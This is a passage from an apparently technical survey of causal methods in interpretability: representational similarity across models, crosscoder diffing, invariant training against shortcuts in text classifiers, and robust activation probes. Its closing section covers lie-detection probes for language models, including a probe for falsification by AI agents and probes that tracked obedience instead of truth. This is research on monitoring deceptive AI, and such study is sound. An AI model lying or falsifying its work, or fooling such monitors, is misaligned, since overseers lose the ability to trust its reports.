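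The counterfactual level is less clear-cut for language models than for people or economies. A researcher can find out what would have happened if one activation had been different by changing it and rerunning the same prompt, which nobody can do with a patient who has already taken a drug. But finding out what the model would have done if it had recognized the request as harmful is much harder, because the researcher must first know which change to the activations amounts to recognizing harm and what else to hold fixed.

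In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could interpret about half as stronger than the evidence supported. The result depends on how they read verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely.

By this standard, Dasgupta and colleagues' projection measurements and the ranking of heads by stability are correlational. The swaps and steering experiments are interventions, and they support the claim that changing certain components changes the output for the tested prompts, but not that the model represents meaning in those components.

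Even a valid intervention doesn't show that the model uses the right property for the task. In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) check whether it does by using a causal diagram of which properties should matter. To complete "orangutans are ___" with a broader category, a model should use the relation between a kind and its category, but not whether the subject is singular or plural. They train a probe to read each property from an activation, change the activation just enough for the probe to read a different value, and run the remaining layers on the result.

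One test uses 14 tasks for two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Each task depends on one relation between words. A model's prediction should change when researchers alter that relation and stay the same when they alter any of the other 13. If altering one of the others changes the prediction, the model may be relying on a shortcut. This inference holds only if the intervention changes just one property, which is difficult to ensure. In earlier work on BERT, researchers removed information from early layers that a linear probe could use, but later layers often recovered it.

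## Matching latent factors across models and layers

If a factor appears in only one language model, it may be an accident of that model's training. Finding it in another, separately trained model would make this less likely. The models, or the layers of one model, then serve as the environments. But first one has to match the features of one model to those of the other, and a number's position in the activation doesn't show which feature it matches. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, point out that one can swap two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, without changing what the network computes.

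Suppose model A represents sentiment s and formality t, two independent factors with variance 1, as (s, t), while model B represents them as (t, 3s). The first coordinates of the two models are uncorrelated, and so are the second ones, yet both models contain exactly the same information. Three common methods can detect this:

- **A linear map** predicts B's activations from A's on the same texts. Its accuracy on held-out texts measures the match.
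- **Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds the weighted sum of A's coordinates and the weighted sum of B's that correlate most strongly. It then looks for further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations.
- **Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** checks whether texts that are similar in A are also similar in B. It ignores rotations and uniform changes of scale.

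In the example, the linear map and CCA give a perfect score, while the usual linear version of CKA gives 0.78, because B stretches sentiment more than formality. CCA can find matches that don't exist. With 768 numbers per activation and only 1,000 texts, more than 500 of the 768 correlations equal 1 even if both sets of activations are unrelated random numbers. Researchers therefore often run CCA on only the main directions found by PCA, a method called SVCCA.

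Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues argue in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that a measure of representational similarity should ignore exactly those changes to a representation that leave the model's predictions the same. For the last layer of a language model, we can work out these changes mathematically.

### When equal predictions imply matching representations

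A language model usually computes the probability of the next token y after a text x as

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y)),

where f(x) is the activation just before the last linear layer and g(y) is a learned vector for the token. Roeder and colleagues prove that if two such models make the same predictions, their activations f(x) are the same up to an invertible linear map. The proof takes four steps:

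1. For any two tokens a and b, the log of the ratio of their probabilities is (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x).
2. If two models make the same predictions, this number is the same in both for every text and every pair of tokens.
3. If activations have M numbers, take M pairs of tokens and collect their difference vectors in a matrix L for one model and L′ for the other. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = A f(x), with the same matrix A for every text.

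The last step needs at least M + 1 tokens with sufficiently varied vectors. This is easy to satisfy in GPT-2, whose smallest version has 768 numbers per activation and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

So if a linear probe can predict sentiment from one model's last layer, an equally accurate probe exists for the other model's last layer. But the theorem doesn't identify sentiment itself, because A may mix it with any other factor.

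Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences using SVCCA. The last layers were much more similar across models than three earlier layers were. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer, but it's also a reason for caution because researchers often read concepts from the middle layers.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models whose activations differ in length and drops the requirement of varied vectors. Suppose an activation contains s, t and a third number u, and every token vector has a zero in the third place. Then u never affects the predictions, and another model could replace it with u² or with noise. The paper proves that two models make the same predictions exactly when the parts of their activations that affect predictions are equal up to an invertible linear map.

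This also shows which linear properties equivalent models must share. In some models, the odds of answering "yes" rather than "no" to the question "Is the text written in English?" are a linear function of the activation for the text alone, without the question. If this holds in one model and involves only the parts of the activation that affect predictions, it holds in every model that makes the same predictions. Another well-known linear property is that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Equivalent models share this property only within the subspace that affects predictions.

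Trained models would satisfy these conditions if each matched the true distribution of text perfectly. Marconato and colleagues argue that models may not match it, because a fixed activation length limits what a model can represent and because the formula gives every possible text a nonzero probability, even sequences that never occur in real text. The models must also use the same tokens.

### Almost equal is not enough

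Real models make similar but not identical predictions. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models' predictions can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence even when no linear map can match their representations.

Two models can have almost the same output probabilities even when no linear map turns one's activations exactly into the other's. Suppose a model chooses between four answers and has two-dimensional activations. Texts with answer 1, 2, 3 or 4 have activations of length 1 pointing east, north, west and south, and each answer's token vector points the same way with length 10. A second model is identical except that the directions for answers 2 and 3 are swapped, for both activations and token vectors. Both models give the right answer a probability of 99.99%, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.0005. But the activations for answers 1 and 3 are opposite in the first model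 and at right angles in the second. A linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite, so none can match the two sets of activations exactly, and the best one explains only half the variance.

The models differ in how they rank the wrong answers, which barely affects the KL divergence because those answers are so unlikely. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proposes a distance based on differences in log-probabilities, and proves that two models close by this measure have linearly similar representations. In distillation, where a student model is trained to imitate a teacher's outputs, minimizing KL divergence can reproduce the teacher's predictions while losing concepts that a linear probe could read in the teacher. In experiments on synthetic data and images, training on the new distance preserved these concepts better.

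Nielsen and colleagues also found that, in practice, some image classifiers with similarly good performance had very different representations. In synthetic experiments, though, wider networks had more similar representations.

### Do models converge?

The Platonic representation hypothesis is that as models improve, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. The results on wider networks support this, as does another experiment by Roeder and colleagues, in which pairs of image models became more similar with more training, more data and more hidden units. But each pair learned from the same data, so the experiment is evidence that separate training runs converge, not that models trained on different sources do. The four-answer example shows that good predictions alone don't force models to converge. If they do converge, something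 else must contribute, such as a tendency of large networks to find similar solutions.

A result from Dasgupta and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. They identified which model an activation came from by using the component of the activation that stays stable under paraphrase. For each reference model, they joined these components from several layers into a signature. They assigned a test model to the reference with the most similar signature on the same prompt, using a measure such as cosine similarity. The table gives the average accuracy for four models.

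| Signature from | Original models | Fine-tuned versions | Distilled versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 86.08% | 83.98% | 81.25% |
| Contrastive PCA | 89.33% | 87.53% | 84.65% |
| Invariant component | 95.45% | 94.20% | 92.25% |

The paper calls the original models "base" models, though some were already tuned for chat or instructions. PCA gets 86% without using any information about meaning, so much of a model's identity is in the directions with the most variation.

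These results are compatible with convergence, because cosine similarity depends on the coordinates. In the opening example, a text with s = 1 and t = 0 has the activation (1, 0) in A and (0, 3) in B. The cosine similarity is zero although the content is the same, so a classifier could tell the two models apart perfectly. CCA is unaffected by this difference and would score the models as identical. Models can therefore represent the same content in recognizably different coordinates.

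To test how much of the 95.45% accuracy comes from the layout, one could fit a linear map between each pair of models on one set of texts, apply it, and repeat the attribution on other texts. If accuracy falls to chance, the signatures reflected only the coordinates. If it stays high, the models also differ in content or in some way that a linear map can't undo.

The results for the fine-tuned versions are less surprising than they look, because Dasgupta and colleagues froze the original weights and trained a small add-on, so these versions start out with the original's coordinates. The results for the distilled versions are harder to explain and need to be replicated. The students of Mistral and Gemma are both Gemma-2B models, yet the method traced them to the right teacher 92.6% and 90.8% of the time. Their signatures would have to come from imitating the teacher's outputs, but these students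 were trained on KL divergence, which need not preserve even the linear structure of the teacher's activations.

### One set of features for several models

Instead of comparing whole activations, one can learn individual features for several models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder for this purpose, in what they call a preliminary note. It extends the SAE to several models or layers. For two models, it works as follows:

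1. Run both models on the same text and take the activations h₁ and h₂ at the same token.
2. Encode them together as a single long vector z whose entries are mostly zero.
3. Reconstruct each activation from z, using a separate decoder for each model.
4. Train the encoder and decoders to minimize the sum of the two squared reconstruction errors, while keeping z sparse.

Each feature then has one direction in each model. If these directions have lengths d₁ and d₂, the ratio d₁/(d₁ + d₂) is about 1 for a feature found only in the first model, about 0 for one found only in the second, and about ½ for a shared one.

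The ratio depends heavily on how one enforces sparsity. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares the original Gemma-2-2B with its chat version, using layer 13 activations on a mixture of web and chat text. With the usual penalty on absolute values, many features seemed to exist only in the chat model, but many of these were artifacts. One cause is that the penalty can shrink a weak direction to zero. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.15 to the original's, and the penalty is 0.4 times the total learned length. For the original model, minimizing (0.15 − d)² + 0.4d over the learned length d gives d = 0, while the chat model keeps a length of 0.8. The ratio then makes the feature look exclusive to the chat model, although the original has it too. The crosscoder may also learn the same feature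 twice, once for each model.

Recent crosscoders, including those in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), avoid the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest entries of z across a batch of examples. But *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes an opposite bias in the training objective, which favours shared features because a feature that reduces the error in both models lowers the loss more than one that helps in only one.

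The features identified as exclusive to one model are often hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that they tend to be active on many tokens and to mix several meanings. One remedy, used in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), is to reserve some features as shared, with the same direction in both models and a sparsity penalty only 10–20% as large as for the other features. But the researcher chooses in advance how many features to reserve, so a count of shared features partly reflects that choice. Using the same direction makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned copy, but there is no reason to expect separately trained models to use the same coordinates.

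Even a ratio of exactly ½ doesn't prove that the models share a concept. If all the film reviews in the training texts are informal and all the other texts are formal, one model might represent "film review" and the other "informal". A crosscoder can describe both with one feature because they are always active together. Universal sparse autoencoders are a stricter test in one respect, because they encode one model's activation at a time and reconstruct all the models' activations from it. This works only if each model's activation contains enough information to predict the others. However, they wouldn't distinguish "film review" from "informal" either, unless the texts include some formal film reviews.

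### Do different training runs find the same features?

*Understanding Language Models 2* (Song, 2026) describes a 2025 argument that researchers should check whether SAEs with different random starting weights find the same features before studying causal relations between those features. According to this argument, a relation between features explains little if the features disappear in the next run. The proposed measure adapts the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) by pairing one run's features with another's instead of with known concepts.

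According to Song, this score closely follows the recovery of the true features on synthetic data. SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active seem able to reach high consistency on real activations. Higher scores also go with more similar descriptions of what the paired features mean. But the score is an average, so 0.8 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.8, or that 80% match perfectly and the rest are unrelated.

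*Understanding Language Models 2* calls consistency necessary but not a full causal guarantee. For example, the SAE described earlier merges two concepts because they often occur together. Every run that finds the best solution will include the merged feature, so the runs will agree perfectly even though that feature isn't one of the true concepts.

A low matching score also doesn't prove that the features are wrong. Suppose a model has 2,000 equally useful features and the SAE has room for only 1,000. If each run learns a random half, two runs will share only about 500 features, even though every feature in both runs is real. The number of runs that find a feature is more informative about that feature than the average score for the whole set.

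### Why agreement is weak evidence of truth

Agreement between two models or runs can rule out only explanations that would have made them disagree, so what it rules out depends on how the two differ.

| Comparison | What agreement makes unlikely | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Two SAE runs on one model | an accident of the SAE's starting weights | a bias in the SAE's objective |
| Two layers of one model | a feature that disappears at the next layer | an error that the earlier layer passed on |
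| Two models, same data | an accident of one training run | a spurious correlation in the data |
| Two models, different data | a quirk of one dataset | a spurious correlation in both datasets |
| Two models, one with the suspected link removed | reliance on that link | any other shortcut |

Layers are the least independent, because a model computes each layer from the one before, usually by adding something to it. Suppose each layer gives a measurement of a factor with error variance 1, and the errors in any two layers have correlation 0.9. Averaging 32 layers then reduces the error variance only to 0.9 + 0.1/32 ≈ 0.90, compared with 0.03 if the errors were independent, so the 32 layers give about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Dasgupta and colleagues estimate a separate subspace at each layer and suggest that each may be roughly the previous one carried forward, but they don't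 test this. If so, finding a similar pattern at many layers adds little evidence.

A researcher can test how a factor at one layer relates to the same factor at a later layer by removing it at the earlier layer and checking whether it reappears, as it sometimes did in BERT. If it reappears, the model can compute the factor from other information and isn't just copying it from the earlier layer.

Separately trained models have a similar problem if they learn from overlapping text. In the film reviews, "spielberg" predicts praise. Any model that predicts such reviews well has to learn this, so ten models may all place the name close to positive words. The theorems also imply that models with the same predictions share their linear structure, whether or not it reflects anything real. Marconato and colleagues note that even meaningless strings could have parallel vectors if their probabilities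 followed the right pattern. Linear structure reflects regularities in the text, including spurious correlations.

Spurious correlations can also produce false matches. Suppose model A represents sentiment, model B represents only whether a review names a famous director, and these two features have a correlation of 0.8 in the texts used for matching. A linear map from B to A will then explain 64% of the variance in sentiment, even though B doesn't represent sentiment. Held-out reviews from the same collection won't reveal the error because they contain the same correlation. Shuffling the directors' names across reviews removes the correlation, so the map will then explain none of the variance in sentiment.

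### Designs that give stronger evidence

Models that learned from different text are a better test, as long as the shortcut isn't in both collections. Two models that learned from different websites may still have read reviews of the same films. It's more convincing to change the suspected correlation deliberately:

1. Train one model on the original reviews and another on the same reviews with the directors' names shuffled, so that the names no longer predict praise.
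2. Match their features on texts that contain no directors' names.
3. Add names to new texts and measure how far the matched sentiment feature moves in each model.
4. Repeat the comparison with two models that both learned from the original reviews but started from different random weights.

If a name changes the feature in the first model but not in the second, the first model's feature contains the shortcut. If it changes the feature in neither model, neither model's feature contains that shortcut. The last step shows how much of the difference could come from random initialization alone.

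Training a large language model twice for one correlation would be very expensive, so this approach is more practical with small models. Fine-tuning two copies of an existing model costs much less, but both copies start with whatever the model learned in pretraining. If a name still changes the feature in both copies, the link may come from pretraining, and fine-tuning did not remove it.

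## Removing shortcuts from text classifiers

A shortcut in a text classifier can arise in three ways:

- **The label produces the feature.** The annotators of MNLI wrote sentences to fit a given label. Their contradictions often contained words like "not", so these words now predict the label.
- **A hidden common cause produces both.** People who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and book buyers may mark more reviews as helpful. Positive reviews will then tend to be the helpful ones, even if a positive tone doesn't make a review helpful.
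- **Selection links them.** Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror films will seem to be better.

The last two examples come from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), which shows that the right kind of invariance also depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

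### Does the text cause the label?

Veitch and colleagues want a text classifier's prediction to stay the same if a property Z that shouldn't affect it had been different and the text had changed accordingly. For example, Z could be the sentiment of a review when the task is to predict whether readers find it helpful. Readers judge helpfulness after reading the review, so the text causes the label. There may also be such a property when the label comes before the text, as with a film's star rating, where reviewers have an opinion first and then write a text that expresses it. Nobody can observe both versions of a naturally written review, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that they can check in ordinary data with labels for Z.

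| Causal direction | Source of the link between Z and the label | Predictions should be independent of Z |
|---|---|---|
| Text causes label | hidden common cause | overall |
| Text causes label | selection | among texts with the same label |
| Label causes text | either | among texts with the same label |

The second row also assumes that Z tells us nothing useful about the label beyond the accidental link.

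Requiring predictions to be independent of Z across all texts can conflict with requiring independence among texts with the same label. Suppose the label causes the text, both labels are equally common, and Z matches the label 30% of the time. A perfect classifier that ignores Z then predicts "positive" for 30% of the texts with one value of Z and 70% of those with the other. The first requirement would penalize this classifier, even though it meets the second because its predictions don't vary among texts with the same label.

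Now suppose the text causes the label. Half the reviews are positive reviews of books, and the other half are negative reviews of clothes. Half of each kind are informative, and readers find a review helpful if it is informative or about a book. A classifier that detects only informativeness predicts "helpful" equally often for positive and negative reviews. But it predicts "helpful" for all the helpful negative reviews and only half the helpful positive ones, so it fails the other condition.

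Veitch and colleagues tested both conditions as training penalties on BERT. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews to encode Z, then trained the model to predict the review score. With the correct penalty, only 1.4% of predictions flipped when they reversed the code. The lowest rate with the wrong penalty was 2.8%, and reaching it greatly reduced accuracy. In another test, where the label was the product category, the wrong penalty made the classifier more sensitive to swapped sentiment words.

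Even the correct condition is necessary but not sufficient for the desired invariance. That invariance can also be too strict. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review that really is more helpful, but a classifier that must ignore every effect of sentiment can't use the extra detail.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) instead requires the average label given the features to be the same in every environment. A good feature can fail this requirement when the label causes the text. Suppose "detective" appears in 30% of thriller descriptions and 3% of romance descriptions in every environment. If the two genres are equally common, a description with this word has a 91% probability of being a thriller. If only a fifth of the films are thrillers, the probability falls to 71%, so the word looks unstable even though writers use it the same way. Grunenwald and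 colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the classes balanced in every environment.

### Nine tests with known shortcuts

Their main experiments combine the three mechanisms with three datasets: book reviews labelled by helpfulness, news articles in four subject areas, and film descriptions labelled as thriller or romance. The text causes the label in the first two datasets, and the label causes the text in the third. Each dataset has 70,000 to 101,000 training texts, split equally between two environments. The language model, DistilBERT, stays frozen while ordinary training or IRM fits a linear layer on top.

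They created the shortcuts as follows:

1. For a shortcut produced by the label, they used marker words with 70% and 90% agreement, as in the book-review example from the first section, and inserted them before common words such as "the" and "of".
2. For a common cause, a hidden variable changed some of the labels and also determined the marker. The marker misreported this variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
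3. For selection, they inserted nothing and chose which texts to include. In 70% of the texts in one environment and 90% in the other, an existing property matched the label. This property was the star rating for book reviews and the length of the text for the other two datasets.

The test data reversed the link completely. The table gives accuracy on data like the training data and on the reversed data.

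| Shortcut and dataset | Ordinary, similar data | IRM, similar data | Ordinary, reversed | IRM, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label: books | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Label: news | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Label: films | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Common cause: books | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Common cause: news | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Common cause: films | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
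| Selection: books | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| Selection: news | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Selection: films | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

IRM gained 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points on the reversed data and lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on similar data. The results for a common cause are less certain than the others because an appendix table, which lists results for different penalty weights, has ordinary training ahead of IRM in all twelve common-cause settings. This contradicts both the main results and the text's description of the table.

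Grunenwald and colleagues also chose the penalty weight using accuracy on reversed data, which a practitioner wouldn't have. This probably matters little for the other two mechanisms, because most of the weights they tried beat ordinary training by a wide margin.

### Label noise and the gap between environments

In the tests where the label produced the markers, Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the share of flipped training labels, which was normally 20%. On book reviews, ordinary training scored 41.2% on the reversed data when no labels were flipped and 6.1% when a quarter were, while IRM stayed at about 67%.

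On news articles with no flipped labels, however, ordinary training scored 80.7% and IRM only 73.3% at the penalty weight used in the main experiments. The subject of a news article is easy to recognize from its text, so a classifier trained the ordinary way is less likely to rely on the markers, and the penalty seems to hurt accuracy more than it helps.

They also varied the difference in the shortcut's strength between the two environments while keeping its average strength fixed. Even a small difference helped, and larger ones tended to help more. However, each environment contained about 40,000 book reviews, enough to measure the difference with a standard error of only about 0.25 percentage points. With far fewer reviews, a small difference would be indistinguishable from sampling noise.

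### Gender and actors' names

Two further experiments use less artificial shortcuts. *Bias in Bios* is a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled by profession and gender. Grunenwald and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish ten pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse. They sampled the biographies so that the person's gender was the more common one in their profession 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and never in the test set. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels.

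Average accuracy on the test was 43.4% with ordinary training and 78.8% with IRM. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies (28.3% to 72.3%) than for those with dissimilar biographies (58.4% to 85.3%), as one would expect if classifiers rely more on gender when the professions are hard to tell apart. Even with IRM, accuracy for attorneys and paralegals was still below chance, at 47.1%, up from 8.4% with ordinary training.

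The other experiment added actors' names to film reviews. In 5% of the training reviews, the name was Morgan Freeman if the review was positive and Adam Sandler if it was negative. This rule held always in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. Unlike neutral markers, these names may already have associations from the language model's original training.

| Test reviews | Ordinary training | IRM, penalty weight 100 |
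|---|---|---|
| No name added | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name matches the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM's accuracy varies much less, but the classifier still relies on the names. Adding Freeman to negative reviews lowered its accuracy by 14.8 points, while adding Sandler to positive reviews raised it by 5.1 points, so both names now push the prediction towards "positive". Averaging the two effects gives a drop of only 4.9 points, which greatly understates how sensitive the classifier still is to the names. A penalty weight of 10 gave slightly better overall accuracy than ordinary training (74.5% compared with 73.9%) but left most of the shortcut in place.

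### Constructed and natural environments

These experiments favour IRM. The environments differ mainly in the shortcut, the test data completely reverse its correlation with the label, and flipped labels often make it more predictive than the text. Training only a linear layer also allows fewer solutions that satisfy the penalty without being invariant. Earlier experiments relaxed some of these conditions and found much smaller gains.

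Dranker, He and Belinkov, in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, trained all of BERT on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to MNLI. They added markers that matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, without flipping any labels. On examples where the marker was always wrong, ordinary training scored 79.2% and IRM 83.5%, while a classifier trained without markers scored 88.9%. The gain is small partly because ordinary training didn't rely heavily on the marker, which was right 80% of the time on average, while the text alone allowed about 90% accuracy.

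They then turned to shortcuts that were already in the data. One is that the second sentence of a pair often gives away the label by itself. To build environments that expose this shortcut, Dranker and colleagues followed three steps:

1. Train a classifier that sees only the second sentence.
2. Use its confident correct predictions to find pairs for which the shortcut works, and its confident errors to find pairs for which it misleads.
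3. Sample two environments in which the shortcut works for 70% and 90% of these pairs.

IRM raised accuracy from 62.6% to 65.1% on pairs where the shortcut misleads, but lowered it from 97.4% to 91.4% on pairs where the shortcut works. The shortcut may not be the only cause of the low scores on the misleading pairs, because human annotators also disagreed more about them. For another shortcut, the number of words the two sentences share, the gain was about 1.5 points, smaller than the 3.9-point spread between IRM runs. IRM did worse than ordinary training on HANS, a separate test designed to expose reliance on shared words. With less training data, some IRM runs fell to near-chance accuracy.

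Natural environments are even harder. One task in the *WILDS* benchmark (2020) is to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews, with each reviewer as an environment. The training data comes from 5,008 reviewers and the test data from new ones. Another is to detect toxic comments, with environments defined by which of eight demographic groups a comment mentions. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, the benchmark's results show no consistent advantage for IRM over ordinary training.

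The Amazon task may violate IRM's main assumption. One of the benchmark's examples is a five-star review of shoes whose colour "fades very quickly". A stricter reviewer might write the same sentence and give three stars. If reviewers differ in this way, the environment affects the label directly, as with the hospitals that used different diagnostic criteria.

In *Invariant Language Modeling*, Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021) tried both constructed and natural environments with language models that predict missing words. They adapted the game between classifiers described earlier by giving each environment its own output layer as a classifier and updating the shared body of the model on every turn. This adds almost no computation to ordinary training.

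In a constructed test, one environment contained clean Wikipedia articles and the other contained similar articles with their web-page code. DistilBERT's perplexity on clean articles, which is lower when a model predicts words better, was 4.71 after ordinary training and 4.43 after invariant training. An ensemble with the same output layers but no turn-taking scored 4.66, so most of the gain came from turn-taking.

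With 11 natural sources of text as environments, DistilBERT's perplexity on nine new sources fell from 31.5 to 30.3. It fell further on the sources used in training, from 26.0 to 20.3, which is surprising because a method that discards unstable features should usually do worse on familiar data. The ensemble without turn-taking also improved on the training sources, to 22.3, so much of that gain doesn't come from invariance. But it got worse on new sources, which suggests that taking turns helps there. Average scores on GLUE, a set of standard language tasks, barely changed (72.1 to 72.5), and Peyrard and colleagues suggest that these sources weren't the right environments for those tasks.

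### Sentence structure and subject area

A shortcut can also be an abstract pattern, which a list of suspicious words would miss. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* studies links between a sentence's grammatical structure and its subject area. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a book, had its own sequence of parts of speech. They then tested the models on the facts, written both in their usual structure and in the structure of a different subject area. The largest instruction-tuned model, with 13 billion parameters, had these results:

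| Prompt | Usual structure | Structure from another area |
|---|---|---|
| Wording from training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 84% | 50% |

Replacing words with their antonyms made almost no difference, whereas using a structure from another subject area cut accuracy by more than a third. The low scores for random words show that structure alone isn't enough. The design also made structure an unusually useful clue, because the training sentences described two things only as associated, so their wording gave little indication of which fact to supply.

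The researchers then tested existing models for the same effect, using prompts from an instruction-tuning dataset. When they replaced words in sentiment-classification prompts with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with structures from the same area and 48% with others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% in both cases. Of these models, only OLMo-2-7B is known to have trained on the dataset.

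These comparisons are weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment. The researchers couldn't tell which structures each model had seen with which examples, so they counted a combination as "same area" if the model answered it correctly in the original wording. This means the model had got all the other combinations wrong, and it would probably do worse on reworded versions of them too, even if it had learned no link between structure and subject.

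The study also reports that such links can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. It recommends training data with varied sentence structures within each subject area. This advice fits the logic of invariance, because if a structure occurs with only one subject, no division of the data into environments can reveal that the link is accidental.

### What each method needs to know

The two main alternatives to IRM for text are giving more weight to examples that contradict the shortcut and rewriting texts so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Each needs different information in addition to the ordinary labels.

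| Method | Extra information | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | the environment of each example | the shortcut must vary between environments |
| Group DRO | the group of each example, such as its label and shortcut value | someone must know the shortcut and annotate it |
| Penalties of Veitch and colleagues | the value of Z for each example, and the causal direction | the wrong penalty can make things worse |
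| Rewriting | a way to change the shortcut and nothing else | hard for properties like sentiment |

Reweighting is simple when the shortcut is known. In the book reviews with inserted markers, the marker matches the label in about 64,000 of the 80,000 training examples. Giving each of the other 16,000 four times as much weight removes the correlation and doesn't require separate environments. Other methods avoid annotation by relying on a first model's errors, but they have the weaknesses described earlier.

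In principle, IRM's advantage is that nobody has to identify the shortcut. But in the experiments where IRM worked best, the researchers used their knowledge of the shortcut to build the environments. They could have used the same knowledge to reweight the examples instead. Grunenwald and colleagues didn't compare IRM with group DRO or similar methods, so their results don't show which works better when either could be used.

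Rewriting enforces the desired invariance directly on each example. Veitch and colleagues note that this avoids the gap between their testable conditions and true counterfactual invariance. But good rewrites can be hard to produce. A dictionary is enough to swap "he" and "she", but changing the sentiment of a whole review without changing anything else is much harder.

Rewriting can also supply the environments for invariant training. Peyrard and colleagues left one part of a text collection unchanged and swapped the gendered words in the rest. They then hid gendered words in test sentences and measured how strongly the model preferred one gender. Ordinary training was good at removing this preference only when the two parts were about the same size. Invariant training did as well when the swapped part was a tenth the size of the unchanged part, so it needed far fewer rewritten texts, though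 it still needed the dictionary.

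## Making activation probes hold up on new data

A probe can learn a shortcut, just as a text classifier can. Suppose every honest answer in its training data follows the instruction "be honest" and every lie follows the instruction "lie". The activations encode both the instruction and the truth of the answer, and either one predicts the label perfectly. A probe that uses only the instruction will also score perfectly on held-out examples from the same dataset, where the pattern also holds. It fails when a model lies without being told to, which is the case that matters for a lie detector.

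Testing a probe on a new topic can also fail to reveal the fault. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies on all three subjects followed the same template, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned it.

Most of these results are given as AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that always ranks them the wrong way round gets 0. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that raised false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification, and at 1% it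 caught only 18.9%.

### Lie detectors that track obedience

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight linear probes from earlier work to find out what existing lie detectors detect. Three language models answered the same questions both as 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther, and as an ordinary assistant. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's answer as an assistant, even if it fits the character.

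At first, each answer kept the system prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone revealed the label. Both answers were then placed after the character's prompt. Another test puts obedience and truth in conflict. For example, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)" with "[11]". The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the earlier probes and a new one.

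| Training data of the probe | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements of simple facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Role-play with an incentive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New training data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

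Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below 0.5 on the brackets test, so they usually ranked the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. The eighth scored 0.956 but ranked answers backwards on two other tests. A preference for obedient answers can't explain every result, because the probe in the fourth row did worst of the eight on brackets but did well on the characters, where the truthful answer disobeys the prompt.

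The new probe is trained on simple facts and on questions with a system prompt instructing the model to answer incorrectly. Giving the true answer follows the instructions in two thirds of the training data and violates them in the rest. A probe that detects obedience misclassifies a third of the examples and one that detects truth misclassifies none, so ordinary training is enough to favour truth. Adding an environment with reversed colours to the coloured digits works the same way.

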